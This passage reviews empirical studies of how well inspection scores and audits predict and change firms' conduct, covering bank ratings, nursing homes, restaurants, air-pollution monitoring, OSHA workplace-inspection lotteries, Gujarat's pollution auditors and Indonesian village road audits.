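Bank ratings are harder to test than truck scores, because regulators keep them secret and few banks fail in a normal year. Much of the research comes from economists who work for the regulators.

Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used banks' quarterly accounts. The model usually predicted bank survival better than the ratings did when the last examination was more than two quarters old. Examinations come 12 to 18 months apart, so at any time at least half of all ratings are probably older than that.

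Hirtle and Lopez (1999) reached a more favourable result in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*. They found that a bank's last rating still added useful information to its public accounts for six to 12 quarters. The two findings are compatible because an old rating can be a worse guide than fresh accounts and still contain information they lack. But Hirtle and Lopez measured a bank's current condition by its next rating, so their result partly reflects examiners' tendency to agree with earlier examiners.

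In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that supervisors anticipated most bank failures with high accuracy. They also used differences in how strict supervisors were during the 2008 financial crisis, and found that stricter supervision led troubled banks to admit losses and close sooner. This is evidence that supervisors influence what happens to banks as well as predict it. Prediction is easier here than in trucking, however, because the authorities that rate a bank also have a say in when it closes, while FMCSA's view of a carrier doesn't determine whether its trucks crash.

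Supervisors' ratings clearly failed to predict the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in California on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). According to the review, the bank had a composite rating of 2 until August 2022, when supervisors lowered both the composite and Management to 3. Its Liquidity rating was still 2 when it failed because it ran out of cash. Supervisors had also planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, which had caused heavy losses on its bonds, but the bank failed first.

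One failure cannot validate or refute a rating, and a 3 does not forecast collapse. But the ratings closest to the cause of the failure were satisfactory, while the Management rating indicated a problem. This counts against the regulators' 2026 proposal to give Management less weight. A supporter could answer that the bank's financial risk was material, so examiners who had recognised it could have marked the bank down under the new rules too.

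### Nursing homes

Sicker patients may end up in worse homes, so raw death rates can make stars look more informative than they are. Neuman, Wirtalla and Werner (2014) addressed this in *Association Between Skilled Nursing Facility Quality Indicators and Hospital Readmissions*, a study of 1.5 million Medicare patients who went from hospital to a nursing home. Within 30 days, 24.9% of patients in homes with the lowest inspection rating had died or returned to hospital, against 21.5% in homes with the highest. After they adjusted for differences between patients, homes and the hospitals that sent them, the figures were 23.7% and 23.0%, so inspection stars alone still predicted harm, but only slightly.

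Adjustment can only account for recorded differences. *Do report cards predict future quality?* (Cornell, Grabowski, Norton and colleagues, 2019) used changes over time in how far patients lived from homes with different overall ratings. Distance affects where patients go but should have little to do with how ill they are. Patients who went to higher-rated homes had better outcomes, including fewer deaths. This is good evidence that homes with more stars were better for patients, but it doesn't show whether the star system made those homes better.

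The evidence that scores predict safety is weaker. In *Does Nursing Home Compare Reflect Patient Safety In Nursing Homes?*, Brauner, Werner, Shippee and colleagues (2018) found a weak and somewhat inconsistent relationship between nursing homes' star ratings and measures of patient safety.

No nursing home could have prepared its score for COVID-19, and studies disagreed about whether the scores predicted cases or outbreaks. *Characteristics of U.S. Nursing Homes with COVID-19 Cases* (Abrams, Loomer, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) covered more than 9,000 homes and found no significant link between a home's stars and whether it had a case. Size and location mattered more. *Association Between CMS Quality Ratings and COVID-19 Outbreaks in Nursing Homes* (Bui, See and colleagues, 2020) covered only 123 homes, all in West Virginia, but found that the odds of an outbreak were 94% lower in homes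 with four or five stars than in homes with one.

*Nursing home quality, COVID-19 deaths, and excess mortality* (Cronin and Evans, 2022) helps to reconcile these findings using inspection ratings. Better-rated homes were no better at keeping the virus out, but once it was in, fewer residents caught it and fewer died of it. However, these homes had more deaths from other causes, and by late April 2021 five-star homes had seen 8.4% more deaths in total than one-star homes. Cronin and Evans suggest that preventing infection may have harmed residents in other ways. If so, whether the stars predicted harm depends on whether one counts only COVID-19 deaths or all deaths.

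### Which items carry the prediction, and for whom

In trucking, the best predictors are closely tied to the harm: speeding, tired driving, bad brakes and earlier crashes. FMCSA has found that carriers involved in crashes are likely to have more of them, whoever was at fault. Records of licences and medical certificates add little or nothing to the prediction. In nursing homes, before adjustment, staffing separated good homes from bad more sharply than inspections did. In Neuman and colleagues' study, 25.5% of patients in the worst-staffed homes died or returned to hospital, against 19.8% in the best-staffed. Banks are the exception, since at Silicon Valley Bank a judgment about managers gave an earlier warning than the finances, which looked acceptable until late.

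Each scheme disadvantages small firms in a different way. In GAO's data, 72% of carriers had no truck score, mostly for lack of inspections. Among small carriers that do have scores, alerts are good at identifying a group with a higher crash rate. In the 2014 test, FMCSA found that flagged carriers with five or fewer vehicles had a crash rate 137% higher than unflagged ones, compared with 60% higher for carriers with more than 500 vehicles. But the 24,647 small carriers it flagged had only 4,336 crashes in total, so at least 82% of them had none.

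Every bank and nursing home gets a rating, however small it is. But small, well-rated banks wait longest between examinations, so their ratings have more time to become outdated. Chance also affects a small nursing home's result more, because inspectors review fewer residents.

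## What firms do when they are checked and when they are not

A good score may show only that a firm was careful to begin with. To learn whether checking changes what firms do, researchers use natural experiments, in which inspectors happen to check a firm on some days, or on some things, and not on others. They also need a record of what the firm does when no inspector is there, which few industries have. Much of the evidence comes from nursing homes, because the US government has their daily payroll data and their patients' dates of death.

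### Nursing homes on inspection day

Nursing homes get no official warning of an inspection, but they know that one must come within 15 months of the last. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a Long Island administrator had called the inspection period "our Super Bowl".

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied inspections at more than 15,000 homes, using payroll data from 2017 to 2019. They compared each home's activity around an inspection with its activity one to three months before and after, adjusting for season and day of the week. For each measure, the table shows the change on the day it moved most.

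| Measure | Change on the peak day |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by nurses | +8.0% |
| Hours worked by nurse assistants | +3.4% |
| Hours worked by all staff | +5.9% |
| New admissions | −9% |
| Patients sent away who returned to a nursing home within two weeks | +4.3% |

The day after the inspection, staffing was back at its usual level or slightly below. Almost all the extra patients sent away went to hospital and then came back to the same home. Sending patients away gives a home more staff per resident without hiring, but it may also put people in hospital who do not need to be there. Vaccinations against flu and pneumococcal disease also rose, but that effect faded within two weeks as new patients replaced the vaccinated ones.

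The main doubt is how much of this is done to impress inspectors. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, think that homes call people in partly to do the work an inspection requires, such as guiding inspectors around, finding records and answering questions. That explains the vaccinations less well. Chen and Dillender also found bigger increases in staff hours at for-profit homes, homes with poor earlier ratings and homes in more competitive areas, all of which probably gain more from a better rating.

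It is also unclear whether homes know the date in advance. Vaccinations and hospital transfers peak earlier than staffing does, which suggests some do. But Gandhi and colleagues obtained the inspections' start dates and found staffing jumped on the day the inspectors arrived. They conclude that homes mostly respond to the general risk of an inspection, not to tip-offs.

In an early draft of *Gaming of Quality Inspection*, Huang and Hirth (2015) asked whether the star ratings made this behaviour worse. They used daily staffing reports from Oklahoma for 2007 and for 2010 to 2012, before and after the ratings launched in December 2008. Over the whole period, staffing per resident was 6.3% higher on inspection days. The difference was 5.0% before the ratings and 7.9% after, and it grew only at homes with worse patient outcomes.

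However, staffing on ordinary days was also 9.2% higher after the ratings began. For a home that used 100 staff-hours a day, that is more than 3,300 extra hours a year. The spike during inspections grew too, but this adds only about nine hours over a three-day inspection. If the ratings caused both changes, they encouraged homes to add staff for show, but they added far more staff time on ordinary days.

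That is far from certain, because Huang and Hirth had no group of homes without ratings to compare with, so the 9.2% would include the effect of anything else that raised staffing in Oklahoma in those years. They also warn that their sample may be unrepresentative, since 30% to 50% of homes had reported on paper and they had not finished transcribing those reports.

### The months between inspections

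Gandhi and colleagues followed homes from one inspection to the next. About three-quarters of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. A home has almost no chance of a new standard inspection for the first 35 weeks or so, and after that the weekly chance climbs to around 10%.

A study of nursing homes measured effort with an index based mainly on staffing hours per resident and the use of antipsychotic drugs. Effort remained elevated but declined for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check whether the home had fixed its faults. It was lowest midway between inspections and rose as the next one became likely. In states with shorter gaps between inspections, homes raised their effort sooner, which is good evidence that they respond to the risk of inspection.

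This can be consistent with Chen and Dillender's finding that staffing returns to normal within a day, because they take normal staffing from the period one to three months either side of an inspection. In that period a home is either expecting a revisit or starting to expect the next inspection, so staffing can fall back to that level and still be higher than it will be in the middle of the cycle.

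Deaths followed the opposite pattern. When effort was one standard deviation higher, patients were 5.4% less likely to die in the next four weeks. Effort moves by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation over the cycle, so deaths vary by less than 1%. Gandhi and colleagues also checked whether homes admitted healthier patients at some points in the cycle than at others. They predicted each patient's survival from information that predated the admission, and the prediction did not change over the cycle.

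They then used a model to estimate what would happen under other schedules:

- Without any inspections, about 886 more patients would die each year.
- If inspections were as frequent as now but came at unpredictable times, they would save 10% more lives, or about 89 a year. Raising the number of inspections by 10% would do the same.
- If homes knew exactly when inspections would come, the inspections would save 12.9% fewer lives.

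Unpredictable timing helps because each increase in the risk of inspection adds less effort than the last. A steady risk of about 2% a week therefore produces more effort than eight months of almost no risk followed by a few months of high risk. However, some homes would go longer between inspections, so regulators would know slightly less about them (2.7% less in the average week). The estimate of 886 lives is the least certain of these figures because every home in the data faced inspections.

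### Restaurants with an hour's warning

Many casinos, hotels and malls in Las Vegas have several restaurants each, and a health inspector often checks several restaurants in the same building in one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning. The others can hear that an inspector is in the building, and have an average of 84 minutes before their turn.

*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske 2020) uses 8,375 inspections between 2014 and 2020 to compare each of 1,312 restaurants when it was inspected first and when it was inspected later in the order. When a restaurant was first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning.

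The violations that disappeared were mostly ones that staff could fix quickly. Inspectors found 26% more lapses in procedure, such as failing to wash hands, at restaurants that had no warning. For problems that take longer to fix, such as bad plumbing or pests, the difference was 5% and close to zero.

Inspectors choose the order of their inspections, so they might start with the restaurants they expect to be worst. They seem to do this to some extent, because the raw difference in demerits is 46% but drops to 21% when each restaurant is compared with itself. A restaurant could also be inspected first on days when it is unusually dirty. Makofske tested this by controlling for the restaurant's previous score and by looking only at inspectors who had not done its last inspection. The difference was a little smaller but still clear. Inspector fatigue doesn't explain it either, since the difference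 remained when he dropped every later inspection that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift.

Restaurants had some warning of 40% of the inspections in this sample, so the official records make them look cleaner than they usually are. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a large building at once, which the health district already does occasionally.

### Inspections by appointment

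The Las Vegas comparison shows how restaurants respond to a warning, but not whether those that can count on warnings become careless the rest of the time. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) tests this in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, because of COVID-19, the county began using video calls to inspect kitchens in or near places such as hospitals and nursing homes. Inspectors had to book these calls in advance, while most other food businesses still got surprise visits.

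Inspectors may record fewer violations on a video call because they see less on a screen. Makofske therefore started with five violations that depend on a test that works as well on video, such as holding a thermometer in the food. Relative to businesses that still got surprise visits, businesses inspected by video had 53% fewer of these violations recorded. The drop disappeared entirely when surprise visits resumed.

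Makofske then looked at violations of every kind, which fell by 41% during the video inspections. At the first surprise visit afterwards, they were 28% above their level before the change. By then inspectors could see everything again, but the kitchens had got used to having notice. They had probably become less clean as a result, which would mean that the threat of surprise visits had been keeping them cleaner on days when no inspector came.

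The main doubt is whether the pandemic caused some of the 28%, since hospital and nursing-home kitchens may have had a harder time than ordinary restaurants in those years. But deterrence would explain why violations rose especially sharply at higher-risk businesses with bad records, and hardly at all at lower-risk businesses with a perfect record in 2018. This supports moving some inspections from firms with good records to firms with bad ones.

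### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores counties on air pollution, using monitoring stations to decide whether each county meets the limits on particles in the air. A county that fails faces tougher rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many stations use filters that staff have to collect and analyse by hand. The EPA estimated in 1993 that such a station cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It therefore lets many stations run one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

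*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at stations that sample one day in six. Near 1,193 monitoring stations, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days.

It is hard to think of anything else that follows a six-day cycle, and Zou's other tests support the same explanation. The gap did not appear around stations that ran every day, or around more than 800 stations that measured pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the same calendar. When 490 of the stations that ran every sixth day shut down, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on the days when they would have run, while the other days hardly changed. So polluters had been cutting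 back on monitored days, not just moving their pollution to the days in between.

The gap was more than 7% when the county's average in the previous month was over the annual limit, and there was no gap when recent pollution was far below the limit. This fits the prediction that organisations respond most when they are near a threshold.

Zou can't tell from satellite data who cut back. Factories would struggle to coordinate, and they rarely see last month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they can issue warnings that ask the public to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, but the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. The satellite also passes only once a day, in mid-morning, and measures the whole column of air, including air far above the ground.

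More frequent checks seem to help. Around stations that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Zou still found a response, however, at those far from any daily station.

Local governments can also avoid bad air-quality readings by not sampling on days when they expect pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitoring stations stopped sampling on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One station in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 stations, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Requiring daily sampling would not solve this, because the missing data are from days when the stations were already supposed to run.

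### Reported and unreported care

These comparisons mostly concern the timing of inspections. The dispute over scoring also concerns which items inspectors check, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

In 2002, CMS started publishing some measures of care quality for each nursing home but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after that, scores on the published measures improved and scores on the unpublished ones got worse. She found no sign that homes had cut the resources they put into care, so the natural explanation is that they moved effort from unpublished aspects of care to published ones. The two-task model predicts this when tasks compete for effort.

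In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that non-profit homes responded to disclosure in the same way as for-profit ones, and to the same extent.

By contrast, records from 13,683 homes that took in patients after a hospital stay show that, between 1999 and 2005, both published and unpublished aspects of these patients' care improved overall once the website had opened. But homes with low published scores improved less on the unpublished measures, or got worse.

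There are several ways to reconcile this with Lu's result:

- Homes may differ in whether their tasks compete. The number of professional nurses per resident was falling nationally, but it fell less at high-scoring homes. A home with enough nurses may be able to improve everything, while a short-staffed one has to choose. The average can then go either way, depending on which homes and patients are in the sample.
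- Some unpublished measures may be close to the published ones. A nurse who asks patients about pain more often will probably notice other symptoms too, but she won't have more time to help people eat.
- Care may have been improving anyway. The website covered most homes at once, so a comparison of before and after could mistake a general improvement for a benefit of publishing scores.
- The homes' own nurses fill in the assessments, so better paperwork can look like better care.

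The differences between homes are the most convincing of these, because the uneven gains are visible in the data.

A citation gives a home a stronger reason to improve on the cited standard than on others. In a newer study of the same question, Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of citation between 2017 and 2019, comparing cited homes with homes that never received that citation. After a citation for not having a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, violations of that rule fell by more than 40%, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Leaving out the days around the next inspection made little difference to the result.

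Other citations had no measurable effect. Homes cited for not having "enough nurses" did not increase their nurses' hours, perhaps because "enough" has no exact meaning. The effective citations generally involved precise standards or heavier penalties.

Items that were not cited hardly got better or worse. The main exception was late paperwork on residents' assessments, where a citation for either of two kinds of lateness also improved the other. Other homes within five miles did not improve. So a citation for one fault neither made the whole home better run nor took effort away from its other work, at least for the outcomes Chen and Dillender could track.

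### Restaurant grades and illness

The best-known test of whether posting a score makes people healthier comes from Los Angeles County, where restaurants began to display letter grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. This looked like strong evidence for grading because restaurants have no control over hospital records.

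Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the apparent effect of restaurant grades on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Illness fell in the same way in other southern California counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 a month to 125 and then ends, admissions drop by 20% even if no restaurant changes anything.

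This removes the most cited evidence that grading restaurants prevents illness, and leaves the work on nursing-home deaths as better evidence that inspections affect health. Restaurant grades could still be useful. Many people get food poisoning at home, so a real improvement in restaurants might be hard to see in hospital admissions.

### What a response to a visit proves

A firm that does better on inspection day than on other days can do better than it usually does, and its score overstates its usual performance. This matters most for absolute scores. If a nursing home needs a certain number of nurses to be safe and has them only while inspectors are there, passing the inspection is little evidence that the home is usually safe.

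Relative scores can still be informative, because if every home adds about 6% to its staffing, the order stays the same. Chen and Dillender tested this with 5.6 million patients, using people's tendency to go to a nearby home. Going to a home with an above-median inspection rating for its state lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2%. The link was stronger among homes whose staffing rose less during inspections, so window-dressing seems to make the ranking less accurate. Inspection ratings explained only about a tenth of the differences in homes' effects on deaths.

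Inspections can improve conduct on ordinary days even if there is a spike on inspection day. After a visit, a nursing home still expects another one eventually. If that expectation makes it more careful every day, comparing inspection days with ordinary days will miss the benefit, since it is present in both. Researchers can see it only when the threat of inspection changes. The threat did change for the nursing homes and the Arizona kitchens, and conduct on days without an inspector seems to have changed with it. Polluters knew that nobody was measuring on five days out of six, and there was no sign that they held back on those days. Checking apparently affects conduct on unchecked days when firms can't tell which days those are.

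There is less evidence that improvement spreads to unchecked items. Lu found that these got worse, Chen and Dillender found almost no effect, and only the better-scoring homes clearly improved on both checked and unchecked items. Surprise can't help when a firm knows that an item never counts. These studies could also cover only items that somebody had recorded for another purpose, so they would not detect neglect of work that nobody records.

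## What randomised experiments on inspections and auditors found

OSHA often inspects workplaces where someone has been hurt or has complained. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, and a simple comparison makes inspections look harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical adjustment can still give very inaccurate results, because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Comparing injury rates before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, because rates usually drop soon after a spike even without an inspection.

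When a lottery picks which firms are inspected, the inspected and uninspected firms differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. Researchers using a natural experiment must also argue that nothing else set the two groups apart, and that argument failed for the Los Angeles restaurant grades.

Schemes that admit only good performers are especially hard to judge without a lottery for admission. Workplaces must have below-average injury rates to join and stay in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, as the economist David Levine pointed out in testimony to Congress (Levine 2012). OSHA's reports that these workplaces have injury rates far below their industry average therefore don't by themselves show that the programs reduce injuries.

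Levine also complained that 40 years after OSHA's founding there was still little rigorous evidence on what its activities achieve. He would like governments to build tests into many more programmes. Regulators have reason to be reluctant, since a trial may require them to leave suspect firms uninspected because of a random draw, or to use visits on firms they have no reason to suspect. Serious accidents are also so rare at any one workplace that a trial needs a great many workplaces.

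### Workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that Cal/OSHA had not inspected. All had a single site and at least ten employees. Each uninspected firm was in the same industry and region as its inspected partner, and as close to it in size as possible.

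They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that OSHA makes firms keep. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to fix them, which can make it look as if the inspection caused injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

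| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | excludes zero |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | excludes zero |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the uninspected firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Credit ratings did not suffer either. These figures make a large loss of jobs unlikely, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall in sales.

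Costs fell much more than injuries did, which implies that the average cost per injury fell by about 18%. Inspections may mainly have prevented serious injuries, or a few very expensive claims may have distorted the figure.

An inspection saves about $6,600 a year per firm in compensation costs, or $33,000 over five years. Levine told Congress that the saving to employers and their insurers is between $98,000 and $197,000, because he added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims. That range comes from an insurer's survey of business executives. The $33,000 alone is about ten times the $3,400 that a federal inspection of high-risk workplaces cost OSHA in the 2000s, but it leaves out what firms spent on fixing the faults.

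This is the strongest evidence that inspection can improve outcomes. Compensation claims cover injuries from every cause, including causes inspectors would never have checked, so even if firms neglected some unchecked hazards, the gains elsewhere outweighed the losses.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had drawn from, so they could not tell which firms had been eligible but not chosen. A US Department of Labor review therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence "moderate". It adds that inspectors had some discretion to skip firms on the list, so a few comparison firms may be ones they skipped. However, the two groups had similar injury records and similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

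### A federal lottery

A later study used the full list from OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which picked out workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, then for many of them used a lottery to decide which to inspect. The injury rate was a simple score, and workplaces that crossed the threshold went into the lottery.

The trial covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the trial. Workplaces selected for inspection by lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, in the year of the inspection and the three years after it. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries each. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur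 by chance 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". As in California, there was no sign that inspections harmed businesses.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the same lottery and reported a larger effect, 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The extra year explains little of the difference, since both results imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace. Part of the difference probably arises because OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the draw anyway within three years. This made the two groups more alike and hid some of the benefit, and the first estimate did not correct for it. An advantage of the smaller estimate is that the researchers had committed to their method in advance.

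By their estimate, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected an inspection to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Black and Baldwin's example, in which spending on the riskiest firm wastes money, is therefore possible but seems not to matter much here. A score that only predicts harm may be good enough for choosing which workplaces to inspect.

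### Auditors who stopped working for the firms they audited

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row. A firm could lose its licence for a false report, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

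Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For those plants:

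- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

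The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, but late in the second year the engineers secretly repeated some of their auditors' readings too. The clearest results are for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, where the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
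| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the reformed scheme | 39% | 14% |

Clustering like this doesn't prove fraud by itself, because a plant might clean up just enough to pass, but the engineers would then have found the same cluster. Where plants hired their own auditors, the engineers found 59% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported 7%. Auditors probably chose numbers just inside the limit because spotless ones would have attracted more attention.

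Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported fewer passes at the plants that had not hired them. So the reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than only keeping dishonest ones out.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the whole legal limit of 30. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth or so, which were still over the limit afterwards. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account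 for part of the estimated drop, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The plants' response matches how the regulator punished them. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, under a tenth of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or power cuts. When a plant was at more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. The threshold for these penalties was therefore far above the legal limit in practice, and only plants near that threshold had much reason to spend money on cutting pollution once readings were reported honestly.

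Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee can still invent readings if nobody repeats them. Repeat readings help less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but other things could have changed at the same time.

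They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and call these numbers tentative. The study covered only two years, and the engineers who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors, in which case someone would have to check the engineers as well.

### More visits to plants chosen at random

At the same time, the researchers ran a second trial with the same regulator's own inspectors, covering 960 plants according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, under the same title).

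Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But compliance rose only slightly.

The explanation is that the regulator had been targeting the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that when it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The random visits went mostly to ordinary plants and found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish. As a result, Duflo and colleagues estimated in the earlier version, the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

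They then used a model to compare the two ways of choosing plants, and estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, but even poor information can work better than random choice. If five plants in 100 are extreme polluters, a random visit has a 5% chance of reaching one, so an official who guesses right only 15% of the time is three times as likely to reach one.

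Random visits had more effect in California than in Gujarat, probably because the California visits covered only dangerous industries and ordinary firms there had reason to fix what the inspector found. In Gujarat, an ordinary violation rarely led to a serious penalty. Extra visits are unlikely to change much at plants with little to fear from a bad result.

Under discretion, a plant thought to be clean can still get dirtier unnoticed, and this trial wasn't designed to measure that effect. The model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

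### Certain audits of Indonesian village roads

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that in 2003 were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave each village about $8,800, and villagers ran the project themselves. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In the experiment, officials told a random group of villages, after they received the money but before they started building, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

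Olken's team measured theft independently. Engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. The team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. They also built four short roads to learn how much sand and rock is lost in honest construction.

In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. The difference is borderline significant for the road alone and clearer when culverts and retaining walls are included. Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, so the effect came from the threat of an audit.

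Almost none of the theft was in prices, even without the threat of an audit. Officials reported honest prices for materials and then claimed for more than they used. Quantities were harder to check than prices, because anyone can ask a supplier what rock costs, but measuring how much of it is in a road means digging.

The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. Audits made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. Among all households, 30% had such work. This resembles the shift to unchecked behaviour that the multitask model predicts, but officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken leans towards favouritism, because people with many other social ties in the village did not gain similarly, and relatives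 were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He calls the evidence suggestive.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was still missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were lapses in procedure, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which are grounds for suspicion but not for prosecution. Village heads facing re-election within two years had more to lose from having the audit findings read out in public, and in their villages the estimated loss under audit was about 6%. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken thinks a lower chance of an audit, perhaps 25% or 50%, might achieve most of this reduction for less money.

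### Who picks the assessor, and who checks again

Whoever chooses the assessors can make a scheme ineffective without bribing anyone. Olken found this in another part of his trial, in which villagers received anonymous forms for commenting on the project. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, though not all the estimates are statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads did, the forms had no detectable effect and the comments were more favourable, probably because the heads gave the forms to people who supported the project.

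In Gujarat, choosing auditors at random therefore helped much more than choosing which plants to check at random. A regulator can use its own judgment to choose the plants and then assign auditors to them at random. Repeating 20% of readings was also enough to change what auditors wrote in the other 80%, because they couldn't tell which ones the engineers would repeat.

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The same issue now arises for auditors of AI developers. India has since moved some way towards their remedy. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Policy Circle doubts that the written rules will be enough without independent auditors, funding and credible enforcement.

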